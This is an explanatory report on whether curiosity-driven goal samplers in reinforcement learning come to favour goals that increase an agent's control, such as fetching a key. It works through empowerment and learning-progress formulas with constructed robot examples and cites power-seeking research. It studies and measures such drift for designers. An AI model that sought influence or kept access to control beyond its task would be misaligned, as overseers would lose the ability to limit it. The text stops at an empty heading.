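# Whether intrinsically motivated goal samplers drift toward empowerment and control goals

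## What is a goal sampler, and what would drift toward control mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Usually a designer writes the reward and so fixes the task. Some researchers in robotics and machine learning instead build agents that choose their own tasks, guided by internal signals such as how new an outcome is or how fast the agent is improving. They call this intrinsic motivation, a term borrowed from psychology.

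An agent that picks its own goals may come to favor some kinds over others. This report is about goals that increase the agent's influence over its surroundings when achieved, such as getting a key. If an agent designed to be curious came to favor such goals, its designer would want to know whether its internal signals had caused this. No published experiment seems to have measured this tendency directly, so the evidence consists of the mathematics of the signals, results that researchers gathered for other purposes, and small worked examples.

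### A robot that sets its own goals

A hypothetical robot has wheels, a gripper and a small tray. It stands in a room with some blocks, a screen that flickers at random, and a locked door. A key hangs on the far wall. Behind the door is a second room with more objects to move. Nobody tells the robot what to do.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022) calls such an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". To qualify, an agent need only select its own goals. Designers may still supply the list of possible goals and the tests of success, and in most of the surveyed systems they supply at least one.

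A goal in this framework consists of a compact description, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, and a goal-achievement function, which measures progress. For the block, the function might return 1 when the block is within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise. The goal space is the set of all descriptions the agent can draw from. Suppose the robot's goal space contains twenty descriptions: eight arrangements of the blocks, "key in the tray", "door open", and ten particular patterns on the screen.

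The goal sampler selects which of the twenty goals to practise next. The goal-conditioned policy takes the current situation and the chosen goal and returns an action. Colas and colleagues write it as a function Π: S × Z → A, where S is the set of situations, Z the set of goal descriptions and A the set of actions. A single policy serves every goal, so from the same position the gripper may move left or right depending on which arrangement of the blocks is the goal.

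Training runs in a loop. The robot observes the room, the sampler draws a goal, and the policy acts on it until time runs out. The robot stores what happened, scores it with the goal-achievement function, and updates both the policy and the sampler's estimates of which goals are worth practising. Then the room resets. Many systems also use hindsight relabelling. If the robot aimed for one arrangement and produced another, it records the attempt as a success at the arrangement it produced, so practising one goal also teaches the policy something about others.

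Some agents have a goal space that their designers defined in advance. Others build theirs from outcomes they have already experienced, and Colas and colleagues point out that these agents can only sample goals within the range of those outcomes. A robot of this second kind can't sample the goal "key in the tray" until the key has landed in the tray at least once.

The sampler and the policy are separate components. Colas and colleagues describe the choice of a goal-selection method as "somewhat orthogonal" to the choice of algorithm for reaching the goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) pre-trains a policy on self-imposed goals, and its goal generator has access to the full state of the environment during pre-training, while the policy has only observations. *HERAKLES* (2025), a system for agents built on language models, has a component called the "autotelic goal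 sampler". It estimates, for the current state only, how fast the agent is improving at each goal, and prioritizes the goals where improvement is fastest.

### What steers the sampler

Drawing goals blindly wastes practice. Half of the robot's goals concern a screen it cannot influence, some of the block arrangements will soon be trivial, and the robot cannot achieve "door open" until it can handle the key. To choose goals better, designers have mostly used one of the following signals.

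A goal sampler based on learning progress picks goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. The robot would practice a block arrangement while its success rate rises, stop once the rate levels off, and return to the arrangement if the rate starts to fall.

Novelty and coverage signals direct practice to seldom visited parts of the goal space, either to find rare outcomes or to spread visits evenly. The robot would put blocks in corners where no block has been before.

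A goal sampler that uses competence or difficulty signals has the agent practice goals that it reaches only some of the time. The robot would skip arrangements that it always or never gets right.

Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, describe empowerment as a measure of how much control an agent has over the world it can perceive. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), maximising empowerment means looking for the state in which the agent has the most control over the environment. In the room, an empowerment maximiser would look for the place to stand and the things to carry that give it the most control.

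Learning progress, novelty and difficulty, by contrast, all compare a goal with the agent's own record, and their definitions do not include influence over the world. The claim that they still lead a sampler to keys and doors therefore needs an argument. It is plausible, since Colas and colleagues see strong connections between samplers that seek diverse goals and methods that maximise empowerment, and keys may well be both novel and learnable for robots in real rooms.

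The field's terms are easy to confuse. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use "competence" to mean empowerment, whereas most writers on goal sampling use it to mean the success rate on a goal. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* uses "empowerment gain" to mean an improvement in the agent's estimate of its own empowerment. Below, "empowerment gain" means the agent's empowerment after achieving a goal minus its empowerment before. A control goal is a goal with a positive empowerment gain.

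### Three things that "favouring control" can mean

If someone watches the robot for a month and reports that it has come to favour control, they could be describing any of three changes, only one of which is drift.

The robot may have gone from sampling the screen's flicker patterns as goals half the time to never sampling them. Many mechanisms can produce this change, and most of them don't involve seeking influence. A learning-progress sampler stops choosing the screen because practice there doesn't change its performance. Other designs affect what the agent notices. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, discuss RIDE, which rewards an agent for the change it causes, measured on learned features of the scene. Training those features teaches the agent to ignore whatever it cannot affect. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*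 reports a similar result for agents that maximise empowerment, whose internal representations leave out features irrelevant to control. A learning-progress sampler and an influence-seeking agent would therefore both stop choosing flicker patterns, so this change is no evidence that the sampler has begun to resemble the other agent.

A goal sampler does not automatically turn away from the screen, either. Colas and colleagues warn that if a pattern comes up by luck on some attempts, the goal can look moderately difficult, and a difficulty signal may register the luck as half-learned skill. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents driven by prediction error that get stuck watching a source of noise. It also describes how empowerment-driven agents can get stuck on a controllable object with many settings, such as a switch that the agent flips over and over.

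The second possible change is that the robot has become more skilled. It still stands by the blocks, but it can now produce all eight arrangements at will, up from two. It has more control over the room in one sense, but its situation has not improved, because a good enough policy could have produced all eight from the start.

Finally, the robot may instead have started collecting the key. This puts it in a more influential position, because with the key in its tray it can leave the door open or closed as well as arrange the blocks, however clumsy it is.

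Recent work on empowerment has exact terms for the difference between skill and position. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish effective empowerment, which scores a set of policies from a given state, from potential empowerment, which scores the state itself. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) states that potential empowerment is the greatest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from that state. In a world without noise, an agent that can bring about two distinct outcomes at will has one bit of empowerment, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds a bit. For an invented example, assume that the measure looks a fixed number of steps ahead and that the key is too far away for the robot to fetch and use in that time.

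| Robot (constructed example) | Outcomes its position allows | Potential empowerment | Outcomes it can produce at will | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice beside the blocks | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Practised, beside the blocks | 8 | 3 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| Novice with the key in its tray | 16 | 4 bits | 2 | 1 bit |

A month of practice at the blocks moves the robot from the first row to the second without changing its potential empowerment. Picking up the key moves it from the first row to the third. The robot's abilities stay the same, but its potential empowerment rises by one bit because each of the eight arrangements can now be combined with an open or a closed door. Only picking up the key has a positive empowerment gain, so only "key in the tray" counts as a control goal here.

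Potential and effective empowerment also differ in working systems. Ji and colleagues trained one policy to seek states with high potential empowerment and a set of skill policies to produce varied effects from wherever the first one stopped. In a simulated workspace with a gripper and three cubes in a corner, the first policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills then knocked the cubes in different directions. Methods that only learn skills raise effective empowerment, but *The Geometry of Empowerment* makes explicit that they do not maximise potential empowerment, so an agent can learn a large repertoire of skills without any tendency to seek out better positions.

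A high score for a position also doesn't show what the agent will do there. Potential empowerment is calculated for an imagined user who makes the best possible use of the position. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people whom a robot assists, stresses that this imagined user is a device for scoring the state, distinct from the goal-conditioned policy that actually acts.

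Nobody can compute potential empowerment exactly in a large environment, so Ji and colleagues estimate a lower bound from the skills the agent has learned so far. This estimate rises as the agent's skills improve, even if the agent never moves. An increase during training can therefore reflect better skills, a better position, or both. Separating the two requires comparing different positions at the same stage of training.

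Position has little place in psychology's account of competence. Lintunen and colleagues use four facets of the human need for competence: noticing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at a task, and growing in capacity. The practised robot corresponds to growth in capacity. The closest match to the key is one part of skill use, recognising when a skill would apply, but this does not extend to going out to acquire such opportunities.

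### Drift and its baseline

Drift, then, is a rise during training in the share of control goals that the sampler draws, beyond the share that uniform sampling of achievable goals would give. "Achievable" refers to what some policy could bring about with the robot's body in its room, whether or not the robot has learned it yet. In symbols, let A be the set of achievable goals in the goal space at time t, let C be the control goals among them, and let p(g) be the probability that the sampler draws goal g. The excess is

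D(t) = Σ p(g) over all g in C − |C| / |A|

and there is drift if D climbs above zero as training goes on.

The raw share of control goals would be a misleading measure of drift, because it can rise when the sampler merely discards goals it can't achieve. Two of the robot's twenty goals, the key and the door, are control goals. A sampler that draws evenly from all twenty spends 10% of its draws on these two. If it discards the ten screen patterns and draws evenly from the rest, that share doubles to 20%, even though each control goal is still drawn no more often than any other achievable goal. Measured against the ten achievable goals, the excess rises from minus ten percentage points to zero, which is not drift. If the sampler then spent 60% of its draws on the key and the door, the excess would be forty points, which would be drift.

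Discovering new goals can also inflate the raw share of control goals. A robot that builds its goal space from experience might start with only block arrangements. When it finds the key and later the door, two control goals join the eight others, and even a uniform sampler goes from picking control goals 0% of the time to 20%. The baseline therefore rises by the same amount. Likewise, if half of the achievable goals in a workshop involve acquiring tools, a robot that samples uniformly would spend half its practice on them, and this should not be read as a motive to acquire tools.

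The field also already uses uniform sampling as a baseline. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) presents its learned goal selection as a possible improvement on uniform random choice. CURIOUS, a system in which a simulated robotic arm learns to handle cubes, divides the goal space into modules. Each module's probability of being sampled mixes an equal share with a share proportional to the size of the learning progress there. One parameter sets the mixture, and at its upper limit the sampler is uniform.

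The baseline depends on how finely a designer describes the world. If the robot's goal space distinguished eighty block arrangements instead of eight, the key and the door would make up 2 of 82 achievable goals, and the baseline would fall from 20% to about 2.4%, even though the room was the same. Values of D can therefore be compared between samplers on the same goal space, but not across different goal spaces. Whether a goal counts as a control goal can also change, since fetching the key adds nothing when the door is already open. Uniform sampling ignores difficulty. If keys are harder to handle than blocks, a sampler that moves from easy goals to hard ones will turn to the key late in training, and D will rise for a while and then fall. This temporary rise technically meets the definition of drift, so the duration of the excess matters as well as its size.

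### Sampler or policy?

Suppose the key keeps leaving its hook. The sampler may be repeatedly drawing "key in the tray" as the goal. Or it may be drawing only block arrangements, and the policy fetches the key as a step toward them, perhaps because the second room contains a ramp that makes stacking quicker. The two cases look alike to someone watching the room, but the record of sampled goals contains many key goals in the first case and only block arrangements in the second. Drift as defined above is a property of that record. Control that the policy acquires as a means to some other goal is a separate matter with its own literature, in which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cautions that knowing what would help achieve a goal is not enough to determine what an agent will actually do.

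The two problems need different remedies. A designer can correct a preference in the sampler by taking "key in the tray" off the list of goals, capping its probability, or mixing in more uniform sampling, as CURIOUS allows. For example, if control goals get 60% of draws against a baseline of 20%, replacing half the draws with uniform ones over the achievable goals lowers their share to 40% and cuts the excess from 40 percentage points to 20. These changes don't correct a policy that takes the key while pursuing block goals. To correct that, the designer has to change what counts as success, for instance by withholding the reward if the key has left its hook, or put the key out of reach.

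The separation is only partial, because the sampler determines much of the experience from which the policy learns. If a robot has practised with keys a thousand times, its policy is good at handling them and can use them to achieve other goals. Hindsight relabelling also lets the robot learn to achieve goals it wasn't pursuing. If the gripper knocks the key into the tray during a block exercise, the robot can record the event as a success at "key in the tray" and learn from it, provided that goal is still in its goal space. Capping the probability of sampling a goal therefore limits how often the robot sets out to achieve it, but doesn't guarantee that the robot stays bad at it.

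Some designs blur this boundary. In hierarchical systems, a high-level policy gives a lower-level one a sequence of subgoals in order to earn its own reward, so "key in the tray" can be both a sampled goal and a means to an end. Agents built from general-purpose language models may have no separate sampler to inspect. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding assistants a body on a simulated island, no assigned task, and a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored. The same model proposed the activities and carried them out. A researcher could still count how often it announced a control goal and compare that count with a baseline, but would have no sampling probabilities to adjust. They would have to change the instructions, the memory files or the model's training instead.

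## Which goals does an empowerment objective choose?

Researchers need a comparison to judge whether a curious agent has come to choose goals like an influence seeker, and the natural one is an agent whose only objective is empowerment. Much of that agent's behaviour follows from the definition of empowerment, and simulations confirm some of it. But its choices also depend on how far ahead empowerment is calculated and what its sensors detect, so the same agent in the same room may fetch a key or leave it on its hook.

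### Actions as messages

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, using a quantity from information theory. They treated the world as a channel with actions as input and sensor readings as output. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, trace the idea to the suspicion that drives as different as making money, staying healthy and leading a gang all involve control over one's surroundings, which empowerment is meant to measure.

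For an agent in situation s that looks n steps ahead, the formula is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the agent's sensor reading after the sequence ends, and p(a) is the probability that the agent would pick sequence a. The mutual information I(A; S) measures how much an observer learns about the final reading from knowing which sequence the agent picked. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), the uncertainty about the reading before the observer knows the sequence minus the uncertainty afterward. If k readings are equally likely, the uncertainty is log2 k bits.

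Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If an agent always turns left, the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes is zero, even if it could have gone anywhere. The formula therefore takes the maximum over all possible distributions of actions, regardless of which actions the agent goes on to take.

Without noise, each sequence always produces the same reading, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S). H(S) is largest when the agent makes all the readings it can produce equally likely, so with K possible readings, empowerment is log2 K. An agent that knows its position on an endless grid and can move up, down, left or right has four possible outcomes one step ahead, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Friston and Constant (2026) still formulate empowerment as a channel capacity, in a model of an agent in a T-shaped maze.

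A small constructed world shows how much a key can add to a robot's empowerment. The world has sixteen cells, and the robot senses only which cell it is in. It starts in a locked room of four cells, and the door to the other twelve opens if it is carrying the key. The horizon is eight steps, which is long enough to reach any cell that isn't behind a locked door, and the robot may also stand still. Taking the key off its hook requires ten steps with the gripper, so the robot can't do it within the horizon. Without the key, the robot can reach four cells, and its empowerment is log2 4 = 2 bits. With the key, it can reach all sixteen, and its empowerment is log2 16 = 4 bits, an increase of 2 bits.

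Now suppose the robot enters a different room, where the floor throws it into one of sixteen cells at random, whatever it does. There are sixteen possible outcomes, as there were with the key, so H(S) is again 4 bits. But knowing the robot's actions doesn't help predict the cell, so H(S | A) is also 4 bits and empowerment is zero. If the floor is merely slippery, so that the robot can choose which quarter of the room it lands in but not which of the four cells there, empowerment is 4 − 2 = 2 bits, the same as in the small room where it started.

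### From a score to a choice of goals

Empowerment scores situations, so a goal sampler built on it has to rank goals by their empowerment gain. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, does this for a simulated agent that has no reward signal at all. A "valence function" measures how much the agent's empowerment changes after it follows a policy, and the agent selects the goals with the largest gain. For a single goal g, the rule is to maximise

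expected Eₙ(s′) − Eₙ(s)

where s′ is the situation in which the agent ends up after trying for g. The expectation is there because attempts can fail. Since Eₙ(s) is the same for every goal the agent could choose in s, the rule amounts to picking the goal that should leave the agent in the most empowered situation.

Suppose the four-cell room also has three one-way hatches. One leads to a closed hall of eight cells, one to the random room, and one to a one-cell pit. Each hatch takes ten steps to open, so what lies behind it does not count toward the robot's empowerment beforehand.

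| Goal (constructed example) | Empowerment afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 4 bits | +2 bits |
| Enter the closed hall | 3 bits | +1 bit |
| Move to another corner of the room | 2 bits | 0 |
| Enter the random room | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Drop into the pit | 0 bits | −2 bits |

The robot takes the key, and it would take a tool for the same reason if the tool let it bring about more situations that it could tell apart. It avoids the pit and the random room equally. The pit holds it still and the room moves it around at random, but its choice of action makes no difference in either. Other agents can also be a source of noise. Salge and colleagues cite earlier work in which the presence of unpredictable agents lowered an agent's empowerment.

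Empowerment maximisers avoid irreversible losses of empowerment but, contrary to a common idea, not every irreversible step. If the key were missing, the robot would enter the hall for a gain of one bit and never get out, even if someone were about to bring the key back. The rule is also short-sighted when applied to one goal at a time. An agent that compared sequences of goals, as Ringstrom's does, could find plans in which a goal with no immediate gain prepares for a later one with a large gain.

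The rule is also risk-neutral. If half of the robot's attempts at the key ended in the pit, the expected gain would be ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0 bits, the same as for walking to another corner. If three in four attempts succeeded, the expected gain would be 1 bit, the same as for the hall.

An empowerment objective doesn't have to treat death separately, because a dead agent's actions all have the same result, so its empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value. Ringstrom's agent has internal states resembling a physiology, and it can become permanently trapped in them if it doesn't carry out the right policies in time. He argues that an agent which selects goals by empowerment gain will avoid getting trapped, because that would end its control over both its body and its surroundings.

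The agent is indifferent between goals that leave its options unchanged, and these make up most of what a learning agent practises. The robot senses only its position, so all eight block arrangements from the earlier example have a gain of zero, however new or difficult they are. Once it has the key, it has no reason under this rule to do anything in particular except stay out of pits. Salge and colleagues contrast this with motivations based on learning, under which an agent can still prefer one of these goals to another because of what it has done before.

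The rule also provides a way to measure drift. The robot's original room had ten achievable goals, two of them control goals, so a uniform sampler would draw a control goal 20% of the time. If the room resets after every attempt, a sampler that maximises empowerment gain will draw a control goal every time once its model of the room is accurate, 80 percentage points above the uniform baseline.

Some writers link the objective to a drive for power. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* suggests that empowerment could explain an animal's will to dominate its pack, and *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) uses empowerment maximisation as a concrete version of Nietzsche's will to power. The second paper also considers whether the objective could enable care for others. The formula has no term for other agents, so whether one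 agent's gains come at others' expense depends on the environment.

### Agents that rebuild their world

Salge and colleagues tested the objective in a world of blocks modelled on the game *Minecraft*. Each turn, the agent could move in one of four directions, take or place an adjacent block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It simulated the result of each action, estimated its empowerment over the next fifteen steps from there, and took the action with the highest estimate. The empowerment calculation tracked only the agent's location, so the agent was in effect counting the places it could reach.

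In one experiment, three agents with different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a small world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lower five levels. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases to the higher levels. Its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the agent mostly stayed at the top. A flying agent, which did not need stairs, treated the blocks as obstacles and cleared a shaft down the middle. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

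The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in worlds the others had rebuilt. The climber's staircases suited the climber best, and the flyer's shaft suited the flyer best. Whether "remove these blocks" is a control goal therefore depends on the agent's body. The swap also distinguishes improving the world from moving to a better position in it. A newcomer with the right body can use a staircase that another agent built, but gains nothing if the earlier agent only walked to a good spot.

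In another world, a stream of deadly lava separated the small area where the agents started from a larger one. Nearly all the agents immediately built a bridge. They picked up a block at a safe distance from the lava, set it down across the stream and walked over. Nobody had given them the goal of crossing, and they never planned the bridge as a whole. Holding a block raised an agent's empowerment a little, because the agent could now put the block somewhere, and placing the block over the lava raised its empowerment again. An observer would probably have thought the agent wanted to reach the other side.

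When the lava instead spread across the surface, no agent died in about fifty trials. Most often, an agent placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Others dug a covered hole and tunnels, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The tunnellers' empowerment was very low just after they dropped underground, but it recovered as they dug and ended up higher than that of the agents standing on blocks.

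These runs support the predictions about tools, hazards and irreversible loss, with some qualifications. The agents had a perfect model of a world without noise. The researchers had also restricted the measure to location, which is a large part of why they saw stairs and bridges rather than decorative patterns. The agents learned nothing during the runs, so the experiments show where the objective leads an agent that already understands its world, but not what an agent would do while still finding out how keys work. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with a poor model may mistake an unexplored area for a noisy one and avoid it, even when exploring it would increase the agent's empowerment in the long run.

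### How far ahead, and with which senses

The robot's key was worth 2 bits at a horizon of eight steps. The following table shows the same calculation for other horizons, without the hatches. The robot stands in the corner farthest from the door, and the hook is at most two steps away.

| Horizon (constructed example) | Cells in reach without the key | Cells in reach with the key | Value of the key |
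|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 3 | 0 bits |
| 8 steps | 4 | 16 | 2 bits |
| 20 steps | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the door is too far away for the key to matter. With a horizon of twenty steps, the robot has time to fetch the key and then walk to any of the sixteen cells, so they all count before it has touched the key. The key is still the only way out of the room, but having it within reach gives the robot as much empowerment as having it in the tray. A far-sighted empowerment maximiser may therefore leave the key on its hook. It would still avoid a goal that led to the key's destruction, because that would reduce its empowerment by 2 bits. A test that counted only acquisitions would miss an agent that keeps access to keys without collecting them.

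Empowerment counts options even when using them would be ruinous. If the hatch to the pit opened instantly, the pit would be a fifth reachable cell and the robot's empowerment in the room would rise from 2 bits to log2 5, about 2.3 bits. Salge and colleagues observed the same effect with the agent that couldn't climb, whose estimated empowerment included all the places below that it could have reached by digging, though it never dug. They mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent could return.

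Sensors matter as much as the horizon. A magnet might let the robot make thirty-two block arrangements instead of eight. If the robot senses only its position, the magnet adds no empowerment. If it also senses the blocks, and can reach every combination of arrangement and cell within the horizon, the magnet adds 2 bits, which makes it comparable to the key. Salge and colleagues suggest that designers can exploit this by choosing which sensor readings enter the calculation. They cite simulations in which agents that could sense how many others were nearby gathered in clusters, because a lone agent could not have produced different readings.

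An agent's empowerment, calculated from its own point of view, also depends on what it can sense at the start. On the endless grid, an agent that doesn't know where it is cannot predict the reading that any move will produce, so this figure falls from 2 bits to zero. Better information about the starting state can raise the figure but never lower it. For such an agent, switching on a light or finding a map could therefore be a control goal, even though neither lets it reach anywhere new.

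### The price of the calculation

Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The block-world agent had twelve actions and looked fifteen steps ahead, so it had 12¹⁵ (about fifteen quadrillion) possible sequences in each situation. In noisy worlds, where counting outcomes is not enough, the standard algorithm for channel capacity also has to process every sequence.

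Salge and colleagues instead drew 1,000 sequences at random and counted how many different states they led to. This can underestimate the total, because the sample tends to miss states that few sequences reach. If a fraction p of all sequences leads to some state, then m random draws find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With 1,000 draws, the agent almost certainly finds a state that one sequence in a hundred reaches, but has a less than 10% chance of finding one that only one sequence in ten thousand reaches. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent comes to favour options it can reach in several ways, which are harder to lose. But using a key usually takes a precise series of movements, so an agent that samples this way will tend to undervalue keys. Two agents with the same objective could then choose different goals only because one has more computing time.

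*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) shortens the sequences by making the steps larger. The agent first learns a policy for each of its goals and learns to predict where and when each policy will end. It then calculates empowerment over sequences of goals instead of movements, so looking three steps ahead means looking three goals ahead, which can be a long way. Ringstrom's *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* proposes this hierarchical form of empowerment as a source of goals for agents that learn throughout their lives.

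A gridworld with a locked door shows the difference. Ringstrom and Schrater calculated how much having the key increased the agent's empowerment in each cell. When they used sequences of three single movements, the key increased empowerment only in a small area around the door, just as the key had no value to the one-step robot in the far corner. The increase covered the whole grid when they used sequences of three goals. Without the key, the agent could perform only one task, so it had zero bits of empowerment.

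The comparison changes only whether the agent has the key. In the notation above, the value of the key is Eₙ(s with key) − Eₙ(s without key). Changes in the agent's position or skill can't contribute to this difference, so it identifies a control goal cleanly. However, larger steps don't remove the effect seen at twenty steps. If the agent without the key could fetch it as one of its three goals, the first map would already include much of what the key makes possible, and the difference would shrink.

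Ringstrom and Schrater argue that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives the agent a reward function, and the agent has no way to interpret why those rewards should matter. Empowerment gain comes from the agent's own model of the world, so the agent can have a reason to value the key, because having it makes more things possible. They conclude that empowerment gain is not only a method of calculation but also a theory of value that adapts to what each agent has learned.

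Empowerment explains well why an agent with many possible uses for its freedom would value a key, but it looks weaker as a complete theory of value. The designer has still decided that the agent should maximise empowerment, how many goals ahead it should look and which aspects of the world its model should track. The horizon and magnet examples show how much the outcome depends on those decisions. The theory also gives no value to an achievement that leaves later options unchanged. This is a serious gap for a goal sampler, since most of the goals it chooses between are of that kind.

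### Equal scores, unequal control

Empowerment can give odd results even with a sensible horizon, perfect sensors and unlimited computing time. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of case where this happens. The examples here are invented but have the same structure as those in the appendix.

In the simplest example, a robot stands in a hallway between two rooms and has to move at every step. After one step it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it must be back in the hallway, so its empowerment is zero. The value keeps alternating as the horizon grows and never settles. The pattern is reversed if the robot starts in one of the rooms. An agent with an odd horizon would therefore choose "go to the hallway" as its goal, and one with an even horizon would choose "go to a room", even though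 the building and the agent's abilities are the same. Letting the robot stand still removes this alternation.

The other case is more troubling because empowerment misses a difference in control. A robot chooses between two rooms and then goes on to one of two parking bays, where it stays. In building B, the left room leads only to the left bay and the right room only to the right bay, while in building C each room leads to both bays. The robot has more control in building C, because it can visit the left room, perhaps to collect a parcel, and still park on the right. But in both buildings it can be in one of two places after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Allowing the robot to stand still would leave its empowerment equal in the two buildings, since this adds the same options in each.

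Empowerment doesn't capture the difference because it measures only where the agent can end up, not the route it takes. Turning building B into building C, for example by knocking two new doorways through, would make the robot better able to do two things in one trip. But the gain in empowerment would be zero, so this would not count as a control goal. Any comparison that uses empowerment as its only measure of influence will therefore leave out some goals that increase the agent's control.

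Turner and colleagues suggest a possible repair, measuring capacity between the agent's choices and its whole path. If the robot always makes the same choice in the same place, building B allows two paths (1 bit) and building C allows four (2 bits), which matches intuition. The same change gives the robot in the hallway 1 bit at every horizon of one step or more. They still prefer a different measure, POWER, which is roughly how well the agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. POWER also replaces the fixed horizon with the agent's existing discount rate, the weight it gives to later rewards compared with earlier ones.

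## Does learning progress favour goals that increase influence?

An empowerment maximiser takes the key because of what the robot could do with it. A sampler based on learning progress (LP) instead chooses goals using the robot's record of successes and failures at each one. If it draws control goals more often than uniform sampling would, the reason must be how the success rates on those goals change during training.

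### From success rates to practice time

Let Cₜ(g) be the agent's success rate on goal g at time t. Absolute LP over the last N episodes of training is

ALP(g) = |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|, with n = N

A rise from 20% to 50% and a fall from 50% to 20% both score 0.3, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. Ideally, a designer would know how much the agent would improve if it practised g next. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) point out in *MAGELLAN* that calculating this for every goal is intractable, so most systems assume that recent progress predicts future progress.

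Designers often treat the choice of goal as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each goal is a machine, and its current ALP is the payout. For the mixture of uniform and progress-based sampling described earlier, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use this rule:

p(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × ALP(g) / (sum of ALP over all n goals)

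Here n is the number of goals and ε is the fraction of practice that the sampler spreads uniformly. CURIOUS applies the rule to groups of similar goals and then picks a goal at random from the chosen group. The uniform part is necessary because the sampler cannot detect that a goal has become learnable if the agent never attempts it.

A screen pattern that appears on 30% of attempts whatever the robot does has an ALP of zero, because its success rate stays the same. In a world that stays the same, a real change in the success rate means that the agent's new behaviour made the goal happen more or less often. LP therefore filters for controllability. Colas and colleagues write in their survey that competence-based motivations are about control, by which they mean achieving goals the agent has set itself. LP is about control in that sense.

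The filter fails if something other than the agent changes how often a goal is achieved. If someone adjusted the screen so that the pattern appeared half the time, the pattern's ALP would be 0.2 for a while, although the robot had done nothing. More importantly, the filter only separates goals that the agent's behaviour affects from goals that it doesn't, and does not measure how much influence the agent has after achieving a goal.

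### Four goals

In this constructed example, the robot has four goals and divides 20% of its practice equally among them. The stunt is spinning a block on its corner, which leads to nothing else.

| Goal (constructed example) | Success rate, before and after | ALP | Share of practice | Raises empowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen pattern (noise) | 30%, 30% | 0 | 5% | No |
| Block arrangement (mastered) | 100%, 100% | 0 | 5% | No |
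| Spin a block (stunt) | 20%, 50% | 0.3 | 65% | No |
| Key in the tray | 20%, 30% | 0.1 | 25% | Yes |

Every goal gets 5% from the uniform part. The stunt has three quarters of the total ALP, so it gets three quarters of the remaining 80%, which brings it to 65%. The key gets 25%. Since the robot can achieve three of the four goals by its own actions, uniform sampling of achievable goals would give the key 33%. The LP sampler therefore chooses the key about eight percentage points less often than this baseline for drift, while a sampler that maximised empowerment gain would practise only the key.

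The shares change as the robot improves. The next table continues the example with invented success rates. Each row gives the shares the rule sets at the end of a period.

| Period (constructed example) | Stunt's success rate | Key's success rate | Stunt's share | Key's share | Key's excess over 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to 50% | 20% to 30% | 65% | 25% | −8 points |
| 2 | 50% to 80% | 30% to 50% | 53% | 37% | +4 points |
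| 3 | 80% to 95% | 50% to 80% | 32% | 58% | +25 points |
| 4 | stays at 95% | 80% to 95% | 5% | 85% | +52 points |
| 5 | stays at 95% | stays at 95% | 25% | 25% | −8 points |

In the last period no goal shows any progress, so the formula divides zero by zero. The table assumes that the sampler then picks goals uniformly at random.

In period 4, the key gets 85% of the practice only because the robot learned it more slowly than the stunt and had nothing else left to learn. This doesn't show that the robot had developed a strong preference for the key, since the stunt would have got the 85% if the robot had learned the key first. Two goals with the same history of success rates always get the same share under this rule, whatever their empowerment gains.

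Without forgetting, a goal's total LP is also limited. Its success rate only rises, so the changes from one period to the next add up to the total rise, which can't exceed 1. The stunt and the key both go from 20% to 95%, so each has a total ALP of 0.75, spread over three periods for the stunt and four for the key. Total empowerment gain has no such limit, because if the room resets after every attempt, fetching the key raises the robot's empowerment by the same amount every time.

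### Luck that looks like progress

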